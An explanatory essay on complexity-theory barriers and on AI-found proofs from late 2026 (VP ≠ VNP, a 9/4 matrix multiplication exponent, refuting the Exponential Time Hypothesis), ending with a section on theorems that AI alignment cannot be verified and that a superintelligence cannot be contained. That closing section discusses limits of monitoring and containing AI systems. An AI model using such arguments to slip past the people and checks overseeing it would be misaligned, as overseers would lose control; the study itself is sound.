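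Valiant proved that, over any field whose characteristic is not 2, VP = VNP exactly when the permanent has polynomial-size circuits. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. He also proved that computing the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

### Algebraic natural proofs

Razborov and Rudich's barrier concerns truth tables, so it doesn't apply directly to polynomials. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk, and independently Grochow, Kumar, Saks and Saraf, devised an algebraic version. It replaces the truth table with a polynomial's coefficients, and the test applied to it with a second polynomial whose variables stand for those coefficients.

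The discriminant from school algebra is a small example. Over the complex numbers, ax² + bxy + cy² is the square of a simpler polynomial exactly when b² − 4ac = 0. This test polynomial equals 4 − 4 = 0 for x² + 2xy + y², but it equals 1 for xy, which proves that xy is not a square. The squares here correspond to the polynomials with small circuits.

An algebraic natural proof needs a test polynomial that is 0 on the coefficients of every polynomial with small circuits and nonzero on those of the polynomial being proved hard. The test polynomial must also have small circuits relative to the number of coefficients. The largeness condition holds automatically, because a polynomial that isn't identically 0 is nonzero at almost every point.

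Showing that no such test exists requires assuming that the polynomials with small circuits form a succinct hitting set, meaning they are varied enough to fool every test with small circuits. This assumption has less support than the one behind the Boolean barrier, which rests on the hardness of problems like factoring that people have spent decades trying to solve. Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, point out that the algebraic assumption is easily seen to be equivalent to the conclusion it is supposed to justify. So this barrier was a plausible conjecture, though many known algebraic lower bounds fit its definition of a natural proof.

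Other limits needed no assumption but covered less. The rank method, a common technique, uses a linear map to turn each polynomial into a matrix. If small circuits always give matrices of low rank and the permanent gives one of high rank, the permanent has no small circuits. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas used this method to prove a superpolynomial lower bound for circuits with a constant number of layers. Efremenko, Garg and their coauthors proved that rank methods can give only limited lower bounds on two related measures, tensor rank and Waring rank. Garlík and colleagues add a conditional limit for circuits of any depth. They show that the whole constant-depth proof can be carried out in a weak logical theory, roughly one that covers reasoning about determinants. If that theory cannot prove lower bounds for general algebraic circuits, as one conjecture holds, then neither can extensions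 of the rank method that stay within it.

### Geometric Complexity Theory

The permanent of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) equals the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). Permanents of larger matrices can also be written as determinants, but every known way of doing this requires a much larger matrix than the original. Valiant asked whether a matrix of polynomial size could be enough.

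Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni made this question the first target of Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that uses algebraic geometry and representation theory and ultimately aims at P versus NP. They consider the set of polynomials that can be obtained from a determinant of a given size by changing variables linearly and taking limits. If the permanent is not in this set, it cannot be written as a determinant of that size. The symmetries of the problem sort the functions on such a set into basic types, called irreducible representations. A type that occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant is called an occurrence obstruction, and finding one would prove that the permanent is outside the set.

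In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that occurrence obstructions cannot give a superpolynomial lower bound. None exist once the determinant's matrix has at least m²⁵ rows, where m is the number of rows in the permanent's matrix. The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it does not rule out finer obstructions based on how often each type occurs.

### The proofs of 23 November 2026

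Anthropic released its proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another about six hours later, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Aaronson (2026) gives both bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's paper shows that circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω(f) means at least a positive constant times f. OpenAI's bound has the same form, with log n raised to the power 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds hold over every field whose characteristic is not 2.

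These bounds are easier to compare with a polynomial when written as powers of n. For example, 2^((log n)^(4/3)) equals n^((log n)^(1/3)). Ignoring constants, the exponent of n is about 2.7 when n is a million and 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For OpenAI's bound, it is about 2.1 and 5.6. Both exponents eventually exceed any fixed number, so circuits of polynomial size are not enough, but the exponents grow very slowly. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ, which is far larger than either bound.

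Aaronson, who had only begun to study the papers, thought their techniques looked similar. Each has a difficult step that compresses or shortens something and then finishes with diagonalization. Fortnow adds that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases, using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, Volker Strassen's theory for comparing algebraic problems when many copies are combined. A rank argument handles one case and diagonalization the other. Vinodchandran's lower bound for PP has a similar outline, with two cases, only one of which needs diagonalization.

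The proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, so the theorem about occurrence obstructions did not apply to it. The proof still answers the question that Geometric Complexity Theory targeted, because it implies that a determinant equal to the n × n permanent must also have superpolynomial size. Fortnow could not say what the proof means for the programme.

Aaronson says diagonalization should let the arguments avoid the natural proofs barrier. In the Boolean setting, diagonalization avoids largeness by singling out one function. This is less clear in the algebraic setting. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's bound also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent. Over the complex numbers, such a bound guarantees that some test polynomial is 0 on everything small circuits can compute and nonzero on the permanent. Such a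 test is automatically large, so the proof can avoid the barrier only if no small circuits compute the test. Nobody seems to know whether any do. If they do, the succinct hitting set assumption is false, so the barrier does not exist.

The status of relativization is even less clear. Aaronson suspects that one could explain how the arguments get past an algebraic form of that barrier, but he wrote that he didn't yet have the explanation. The first commenter on his post asked whether an algebraic form exists.

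Both companies also published versions of their proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. According to kv.by, Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers have accepted it. Anthropic's documentation, quoted by NDTV, states that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Lean confirms that the statement in the formal files follows from the axioms of mathematics. A person still has to judge whether that statement means what the paper claims, but this mostly requires reading the definitions of circuits, the permanent and the two classes, which is much less work than reading the proof. Aaronson regards the Lean verification as considerably stricter than the checks journals normally apply. By late November, nobody had published a full human review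 of either proof.

### Why VP ≠ VNP does not give P ≠ NP

Fortnow explains that VP ≠ VNP is a weaker statement than its usual description suggests. Every VP circuit has an equivalent of polynomial size with only about (log n)² layers, so the true Boolean analogue would be that polynomial-size circuits with about (log n)² layers cannot count the solutions to NP problems. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and circuits with so few layers may be much weaker than circuits in general. Proving the analogue should therefore be easier than proving that SAT lies outside P/poly, though it would still be a major result.

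VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this analogue, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit for the permanent can only add and multiply, and it has to compute the permanent as a polynomial, correct for every value of the variables. A Boolean circuit only has to be correct on strings of 0s and 1s, and it can use the individual bits in any way.

Fortnow illustrates the difference with the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs anything other than 0. For Boolean circuits this is NP-complete even with two layers of AND and OR gates, since a circuit may output 1 on only one of its 2ⁿ inputs. For algebraic circuits in VP, a randomized program can decide it quickly by evaluating the circuit at a random point, because a polynomial of low degree that isn't identically 0 is rarely 0 at such a point. Sum-check relies on the same fact. So a lower bound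 against algebraic circuits only has to deal with a type of computation that is easy to analyse in this respect, and Fortnow sees no technique in the new proofs for handling the full power of Boolean circuits.

### Limits on methods for multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication has a longer record of theorems about which methods can and can't improve the known algorithms. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly, by cutting larger matrices into four blocks, takes about n^2.81 multiplications. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* calculates that for 1024 × 1024 matrices this is about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written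 ω, is the smallest exponent that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers were confident that it was exactly 2.

Most later improvements came from the laser method. It starts from a simpler problem that takes unusually few operations to solve, combines many copies of it, and uses the result to do as much matrix multiplication as possible. The simpler problem is described by a tensor, a three-dimensional table showing which products of inputs go into which outputs.

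Strassen's first example was to compute x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for every i from 1 to q. Written out, this involves 2q products. But

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) − x₀y₀ = λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ,

so dividing by a small number λ gives the right answer with an error of only λxᵢyᵢ. With x₀ = 2, y₀ = 3, x₁ = 5 and y₁ = 7, the exact value is 29, and λ = 0.001 gives 29.035. This takes q + 1 multiplications, one for each i and one for x₀y₀, and approximate methods like this give valid bounds on ω.

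Multiplying a 1 × 2 matrix by a 2 × q matrix also involves 2q products. Strassen's problem is not equivalent to this matrix product, because the index i belongs to y in one half of the expression and to x in the other. If it were, taking q = 3 would give ω < 2.322. Strassen had to discard many of the pieces to stop them interfering with one another, and he obtained only 2.479. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990 with a richer family of tensors. According to Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, more than three decades of refinements to their analysis lowered this only to 2.371177.

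In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained the slow progress by proving that a broad generalization of the laser method, applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, cannot give a bound below 2.3078. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then sorted methods by how freely they extract matrix multiplication from a tensor. The solar method only allows setting variables to 0, the galactic method also allows multiplying variables by powers of λ and letting λ approach 0, and the universal method allows any linear change of variables with the same kind of limit. Even the universal method can't get below 2.16805 with these tensors, a result that Li credits to Alman.

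This last kind of limit arises because computing some tensors takes more multiplications than can be recovered from them. Suppose that many copies of a tensor take M multiplications to compute, but at most M^0.9 independent multiplications can be recovered from them. An n × n matrix product contains close to n² independent multiplications. So if it can be extracted from these copies, n² is at most about M^0.9, and M is at least about n^2.22. Algorithms that start from this tensor therefore cannot give an upper bound on ω below 2.22.

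### How the upper bound reached 9/4

In October 2026 OpenAI released three preprints that lowered the upper bound on ω to 9/4, or 2.25. Li traces the improvement to a technique he calls the untwisting lemma, which shows that the disguise in Strassen's example stops mattering once enough copies are combined. If q copies of a tensor share one of their three sets of variables, however twisted the sharing, then enough combined copies are as useful as if they fitted together properly.

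The proof combines the tensor with a helper problem, which is to multiply polynomials in t while ignoring all powers from t^(2q) upwards. The powers of t label the copies and keep them apart, so a step much like the laser method can rearrange them. The helper requires 2q multiplications, and the combination yields q copies of the target. Cancelling q from both sides leaves a factor of 2, which becomes negligible when applying the same argument to large numbers of copies.

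Applied to Strassen's tensor from the 1980s, the lemma gives ω < 2.322, which is better than anything the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors had produced. OpenAI's second preprint then used the smallest Coppersmith–Winograd tensor to reach 2.258, well below the limit of 2.3078. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ambainis and his coauthors, which covers methods that select parts of one fixed tensor, because the new argument also uses a helper that takes little computation thanks to an algebraic identity. Li points out that the argument falls outside the solar and galactic methods for the same reason. But the limit of 2.16805 still applies to the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, since it covers every way of extracting matrix multiplication from them.

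The third preprint replaced those tensors with ordinary polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications, because one can evaluate both at that many points, multiply the values and reconstruct the product. For (1 + 2t)(3 + 4t), the product's values at t = 0, 1 and −1 are 3, 21 and 1. These determine the answer, 3 + 10t + 8t², with three multiplications instead of four.

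In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) identify two exchanges that turn this saving into matrix multiplication. Let *f* be a fixed polynomial with *a* coefficients.

1. Two multiplications of f by polynomials with b coefficients can be exchanged for one by a polynomial with b + 1 coefficients and one by a polynomial with b − 1.
2. One multiplication of f by a polynomial with 3b + a − 1 coefficients can be exchanged for three multiplications with b coefficients, one of them with its variables in different roles.

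When b reaches 1, what remains is a small matrix product. For example, multiplying a polynomial with two coefficients by one with four takes five multiplications. The second exchange, with b = 1, turns this into three small matrix products, which combine to give 6^ω ≤ 5³, or ω < 2.695. Longer polynomials do better. Using both exchanges on two polynomials with a coefficients each gives

a^(8ω) ≤ (2a − 1)¹⁸.

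With a million coefficients this shows only that ω is at most about 2.36, but as a grows the bound approaches 9/4.

The limit that depends on recovering independent multiplications weakens here. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes 2a − 1 multiplications, of which at least a independent ones can be recovered. As a grows, the loss becomes negligible compared with the total, and the lower limit on provable exponents falls towards 2.

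Amanov and colleagues nevertheless found a new barrier at 9/4. They constructed a function that assigns a value to every combination of the tensors in the proof. No exchange or other permitted step can increase this value, and n × n matrix multiplication has the value n^(9/4), so no combination of these steps can derive it from fewer than n^(9/4) multiplications. A new exchange that increased the value could still have led to a lower exponent. Amanov and colleagues didn't know whether one existed, and noted that ω would equal 9/4 if no valid derivation could increase the value.

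Specialists have reworked the upper bound. Amanov and colleagues extended it from the complex numbers to every field. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) did the same with a different main tool in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's proof did not.

### The matching lower bound

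On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint arguing that ω = 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*, the exact claim is that over any field, a circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it uses. For 1024 × 1024 matrices, that is about three million.

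Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised that anyone, or any AI, could prove a lower bound above 2, since he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If the proof is correct, the barrier of 9/4 that Amanov and colleagues found a month earlier is the limit for every method. Their theorem and the 2015 theorem of Ambainis and his coauthors both state that certain methods cannot go below a certain number, but neither shows whether other methods can. A new method went below the 2015 theorem's 2.3078 after eleven years, whereas apparently none can ever go below 9/4.

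The proof of the lower bound is by contradiction. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, then circuits for checking that each of several lists contains no repeated element could be compressed enough to violate a lower bound already proved for that problem. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, the proof builds on a companion paper on the geometry of the asymptotic spectrum. Versions of Strassen's theory therefore appear in OpenAI's upper and lower bounds and in Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP.

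The Lean proof covers only circuits without division that compute the matrix product as a polynomial identity, while the preprint's claim also covers circuits with division. This difference probably has little effect on the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed for problems of this kind.

When the preprint appeared, nobody had announced an independent review. OpenAI calls its collection of manuscripts "raw research data", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*, and Xataka reports that the company withdrew three papers in October because of a sign error. The Lean proof gives the lower bound stronger support than an unchecked manuscript has, but specialists have not yet reworked the lower bound as they have the upper bound.

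Bill Gasarch, in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), points out that the result doesn't settle the question for Boolean circuits. The lower bound counts arithmetic operations on entire numbers or other field elements, and a computer that works with their individual bits might conceivably do better. Gasarch expects the same exponent to hold for Boolean circuits. He replies "Just wait 35 days" to what he reports as a general expectation that a proof will take a long time.

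## What complexity theorists take the barriers to show

On 25 November 2026, the day after OpenAI released its lower bound for matrix multiplication, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Eight days later Fortnow wrote that he would not live to see one, whether "by man or machine". Both have worked on the barriers and neither disputes the theorems, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty the theorems reveal. Complexity theorists have taken the barriers as signs that P versus NP is a deep question, as guides to new techniques, as hints that the axioms of mathematics may not settle it, and as a record of what people could do at the time.

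### Signs of depth

The case that the barriers reveal something deep rests on their sequence. Arguments about circuits avoided the relativization barrier but were subject to the natural proofs barrier. Combining sum-check with diagonalization avoided both but was subject to the algebrization barrier. Each method proved some weaker theorems but fell well short of P ≠ NP, which suggests that they all lack the same thing.

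Fortnow thinks complexity theorists lack an understanding of computation. Nobody can really explain why neural networks are so powerful, let alone what no efficient program can do. He sees no good approach to P versus NP, and compares using language models to attack it to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still expected P versus NP to need techniques that AI would not find on its own.

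The P versus NP question is also partly about how hard it is to find proofs, including a proof that would settle it. Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length limit is an NP problem, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method finds such proofs in general. But this applies to proofs of any statement, so it doesn't explain why P ≠ NP in particular is hard to prove. The natural proofs barrier is more closely tied to P ≠ NP, because the existence of strong pseudorandom functions would imply P ≠ NP and also rule out a whole family of attempts to prove it.

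A commenter on Fortnow's post objected that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. The comparison seems fair. The time hierarchy theorem also covers every fast program, and its proof takes four steps. So the need to rule out all algorithms can't be what makes the problem deep, and the argument has to rest on the record of failed methods.

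### Guides to new techniques

Kolokolova contrasts this pessimistic reading with a more optimistic one. If no proof with a certain property can work, researchers know to look for proofs without it, including in places they would otherwise have ignored.

Logicians can say fairly exactly what a proof must add to get past the relativization barrier. In 1964 Alan Cobham characterized the polynomial-time functions as the smallest class that contains a few basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and is closed under composition and a limited form of recursion. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani drop the word "smallest" in their theory of relativizing proofs, which leaves room for extra functions that behave much like an oracle. Relativizing proofs therefore never use the fact that the polynomial-time functions are the smallest such class, and a proof that settles P versus NP must use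 it.

Ryan Williams has turned failed proof attempts into theorems of this kind. In one line of research, people try to prove that no program solves SAT in nᶜ steps with very little memory. They assume that such a program exists and combine two moves. The first speeds up a low-memory computation by guessing snapshots of it and checking each stretch between them separately, which adds a "for some" and a "for every" to the problem. The second uses the assumed SAT program to remove one of these, but raises the running time to the power c. If some sequence of these moves produces a computation faster than a hierarchy theorem allows, the SAT program can't exist.

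Williams wrote software to search for better orders of the two moves, and it found none that gave an exponent c above 2cos(π/7), or about 1.80. In 2012 he and Sam Buss proved that no order can do better. A larger exponent therefore requires a third kind of move.

### A filter for claimed proofs

In everyday work, complexity theorists use the barriers to reject claimed proofs. If every step of a claimed proof of P ≠ NP still seems to work with the oracle A, which makes P and NP equal, the proof is wrong, even if you can't find the mistake. A proof that doesn't work with A may still be wrong for some other reason.

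In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a manuscript of about a hundred pages that claimed to prove P ≠ NP by combining logic with statistical physics. In certain random formulas, the satisfying assignments fall into many widely separated clusters, and he argued that problems in P could not have solutions arranged in such a complicated way. Mathematicians and computer scientists who examined the manuscript on Richard Lipton's blog found serious flaws within about a week. Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic involved, found a gap in the part of the argument that used it.

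Another objection worked like a barrier. In XORSAT, each bracket specifies whether an odd or even number of its letters must be true. Random XORSAT formulas have the same kind of clusters, but Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. An argument based on clusters alone would therefore wrongly imply that XORSAT is hard. The critics hardly needed the three main barriers, because this simpler test of the same type was enough.

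Barriers matter less as a way to catch wrong proofs when a proof comes with Lean verification. Aaronson now assumes that any proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. With the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, he accepted the result first and then asked how the arguments had got past the barriers. Barriers used this way help people find the new idea in a proof they already trust.

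### Independence and weak theories of arithmetic

Another possible reason why nobody has found a proof is that there isn't one. Aaronson, in *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, a survey from 2003, asked whether the standard axioms of set theory might leave P versus NP undecided, as they do the continuum hypothesis. (That hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.)

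One independence theorem about oracles is less relevant to P versus NP than it sounds. In 1976 Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft described a program M for which set theory can't settle whether P = NP when the set of inputs M accepts is used as an oracle. On input x, M looks through the first x proofs in set theory. If one of them proves that P = NP relative to M's set, M answers as an oracle B that makes P and NP different. If one proves that P ≠ NP relative to M's set, M answers as an oracle A that makes them equal. Either proof would make its own conclusion false, so if set theory is consistent, neither exists. M therefore accepts nothing, and its set is empty. Set theory can't prove that it is empty, and the independence comes entirely from describing the empty set in this roundabout way. Once the set is known to be empty, the question is the ordinary P versus NP question.

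Results about weak theories concern the ordinary question itself. Bounded arithmetic is a family of theories about whole numbers that restrict proof by induction. Ordinary induction gets from 0 to 1,000,000 in a million steps, adding 1 each time. Some of the restricted theories only allow steps from half a number to the number itself, so getting to 1,000,000 takes 20 steps and each step has to prove more. In 1995 Razborov showed that one of these theories, S²₂, cannot prove that NP lies outside P/poly. His theorem assumes that strong pseudorandom generators exist, as the natural proofs barrier does.

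His argument turns a proof in a weak system into a natural property:

1. Suppose SAT has no small circuits. Take any truth table z, and flip its entries wherever SAT outputs 1. The old and new tables can't both have small circuits, because combining the two circuits would give a small circuit for SAT.
2. In a weak enough system, a short proof that two such statements conflict yields an efficient algorithm that picks out a false one. Here the algorithm reads z and names a table that has no small circuits.
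3. For random z, the algorithm names the old table at least half the time or the new one at least half the time. Either way, it recognizes a large share of hard functions, which would break the pseudorandom generators.

Step 2 fails for somewhat stronger systems, and the known reason also comes from cryptography. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák considered the statements "z is an RSA encryption of 0" and "z is an RSA encryption of 1". The stronger systems have short proofs that these can't both be true, so if step 2 worked for those systems, it could be used to decrypt RSA.

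Ran Raz proved a similar limit without any assumption, for a much simpler system called resolution. Its only rule takes two brackets, one containing a letter and the other its negation, and combines them into a new bracket without that letter. Resolution has no short proofs that SAT lacks small circuits. But it also has no short proof that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole among n holes, which people can prove easily, so its limits are weak evidence about what people can prove.

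S²₂ is stronger than resolution but far weaker than set theory. Razborov argued that an even weaker theory, S¹₂, can prove all the explicit circuit lower bounds known in the 1990s, so his result is good evidence that those techniques cannot prove that NP is not contained in P/poly. But S¹₂ can't express the counting argument that most functions need exponential-size circuits, which Aaronson considers almost the epitome of triviality, so an argument that is beyond a weak theory may still be easy for people.

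For stronger theories, known methods face an obstacle noticed by Stuart Kurtz and two colleagues, and by Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi. Peano arithmetic allows ordinary induction for every statement about whole numbers. If the claim that SAT always needs more than n^(log n) gates above a given input length is false, a finite search will find a circuit that refutes it. Apart from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the known ways of showing that Peano arithmetic cannot prove something still work if one adds every true claim of this kind as an axiom.

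Suppose such a method showed that P ≠ NP is unprovable. The claim that SAT needs more than n^(log n) gates at every length above some threshold would then have to be false for every threshold, since otherwise it would be one of the added axioms and would imply P ≠ NP. SAT would therefore have circuits with at most n^(log n) gates at infinitely many lengths. The argument also works if log n is replaced by a function that stays below 5 for any input anyone could ever write down. Such an independence proof would come very close to showing that SAT has polynomial-size circuits, which hardly anyone expects.

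Aaronson concluded that P ≠ NP is either true or false, even if nobody can prove which, because it is about programs and formulas rather than arbitrary infinite sets, as the continuum hypothesis is. If you proposed one fast SAT program after another to an all-knowing opponent, the opponent could go on forever answering each with a formula it gets wrong if and only if P ≠ NP. Independence has the least support of the four readings, because the existing independence theorems are about theories much weaker than the ones mathematicians use.

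### The techniques of their day

Each barrier theorem defines a class of arguments based on the techniques people had already been using. In 2003 Aaronson thought that a proof of P ≠ NP, if there was one, would need "utterly new techniques". But the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalization, the oldest technique in the field. When Aaronson wrote about them on 24 November, he had no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP would take a day or a year.

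By the next day OpenAI had released two more lower bounds, the one for matrix multiplication and another for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The standard Fourier transform algorithm, from the 1960s, takes about N log N operations for N data points. OpenAI claimed that the number of linear gates required is about N√(log N), with matching upper and lower bounds. After these releases, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far.

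All of these lower bounds concern arithmetic circuits, and the three barriers to proving P ≠ NP remain. Fortnow had seen the same results when he wrote his more pessimistic post. But the new bounds make it harder to infer from a barrier that a problem will stay open for a long time, since several questions that had been open for decades were answered within two days.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

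A month earlier, a widely held belief about SAT had turned out to be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula, it is

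2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

Because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, which refutes the hypothesis. But the ratio of the exponent to n falls very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, a formula with 1,000 variables has an exponent of about 1,050, which is slower than trying every setting of the variables. With 2¹⁰⁰ variables, the exponent is still about two thirds of n. Fortnow predicts that no version will beat the search method that practical SAT solvers use.

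The algorithm also doesn't improve on known algorithms for many other NP problems. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for instance, adds too many variables. If a problem of size 100 became a formula with 10,000 variables, dividing the exponent by ten would still leave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ or so that the best direct algorithm needs. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, and Fortnow says the result doesn't come close to that.

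Hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. For example, you can find k mutual friends among n people by trying every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. The hypothesis implied that, for any method, the exponent must grow in proportion to k. This claim may still be true, but it has lost its main justification.

OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. Anthropic released its own proof, *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which has a Lean version and whose algorithm also counts solutions. The site hosting Anthropic's paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and states that humans understand "some parts".

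According to Enter.co, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams wrote that their role in the review should not count as certification, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and fund a conference. A day before the announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some people earlier access than others. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the review as pending, and no verdict seems to have appeared by early December.

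Other specialists didn't wait for the review. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds, and Fortnow, who had not checked the original, thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. On 28 November, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted a self-contained 18-page proof. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas are their own. Two Lean proofs and several human rewritings make it very likely that the refutation is correct, even without a verdict from the review.

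### Evidence of truth and evidence of difficulty

The people who knew the hypothesis best had disagreed about it. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Paturi was surprised, while Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. The main evidence for it was that nobody had found a faster algorithm. P ≠ NP rests partly on the same kind of evidence, but it is a weaker claim because it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

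Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97 per cent. He lowered it to 95 after the refutation and raised it to 96 after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. His view of how soon someone might prove P ≠ NP changed far more in the same week. He and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about the proof.

Decades of failed attempts to solve SAT quickly are some evidence that P ≠ NP, though the refuted hypothesis shows how such evidence can mislead. The failure to prove P ≠ NP is very little evidence that P = NP, because relativization and algebrization explain why known techniques would fail whichever answer is correct. In William Gasarch's polls of theorists, the share who believed that P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 88 per cent in 2019, although no one had come close to a proof and Aaronson and Wigderson had added a new barrier in between.

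The natural proofs barrier assumes that strong pseudorandom functions exist, which is possible only if P ≠ NP. Evidence that factoring and similar problems are hard is therefore evidence both that P ≠ NP and that this is difficult to prove. An algorithm that broke every such function would remove the barrier, but also one of the better reasons for believing that P ≠ NP.

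## Theorems that alignment cannot be verified in general

Unlike the three barriers, the best-known negative theorems about alignment are impossibility theorems. They state that no procedure can always correctly determine which AI systems are safe. Most of them apply an older theorem about programs or logic to AI. Their implications for a real system depend on how many systems the procedure has to judge and what it is allowed to examine.

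### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If some program H could do this, one could write a program D that uses H to check whether a program M halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it doesn't, so H cannot exist. This proof by diagonalization sets no time limit on H, so it rules out slow programs as well as fast ones.

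Nearly all claims that alignment is undecidable rest on the following reduction. Take any program T and any input I.

1. Build an AI that first runs T on I, with no contact with the outside world, and then does something harmful.
2. If T halts, the AI goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, it never gets that far.
3. A checker that could always tell whether an AI will do harm could therefore tell whether T halts. No program can do that for every T and I, so no such checker exists.

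For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. To know whether this AI is safe, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the argument to every property that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose the property is safety, and a program that never outputs anything counts as safe. Given T and I, take an unsafe program U and write a new program that runs T on I, then runs U on its own input. If T runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it is safe. If T halts, the new program behaves like U, so it is unsafe. A test for safety would therefore solve the halting problem. If silence counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of U. Rice's theorem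 doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

A more intelligent checker would still be unable to verify alignment in general. Fox (2024) argues in the single-author preprint *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, under known physics, no machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could not.

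### Containing a superintelligence

The peer-reviewed paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian et al., 2021) applies the reduction to machines far more intelligent than any human. It defines containment as a procedure that stops a program from acting whenever it would harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a procedure would have to recognize harmful programs, which the reduction shows is impossible.

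That theorem is about all programs and all inputs. To apply it to a single superintelligent machine, the paper assumes that the machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, may include any program and any data. Judging this one machine in every situation is then as hard as judging all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate procedures remain possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of several dozen such theorems, similarly concludes that results of this type rule out 100 per cent guarantees.

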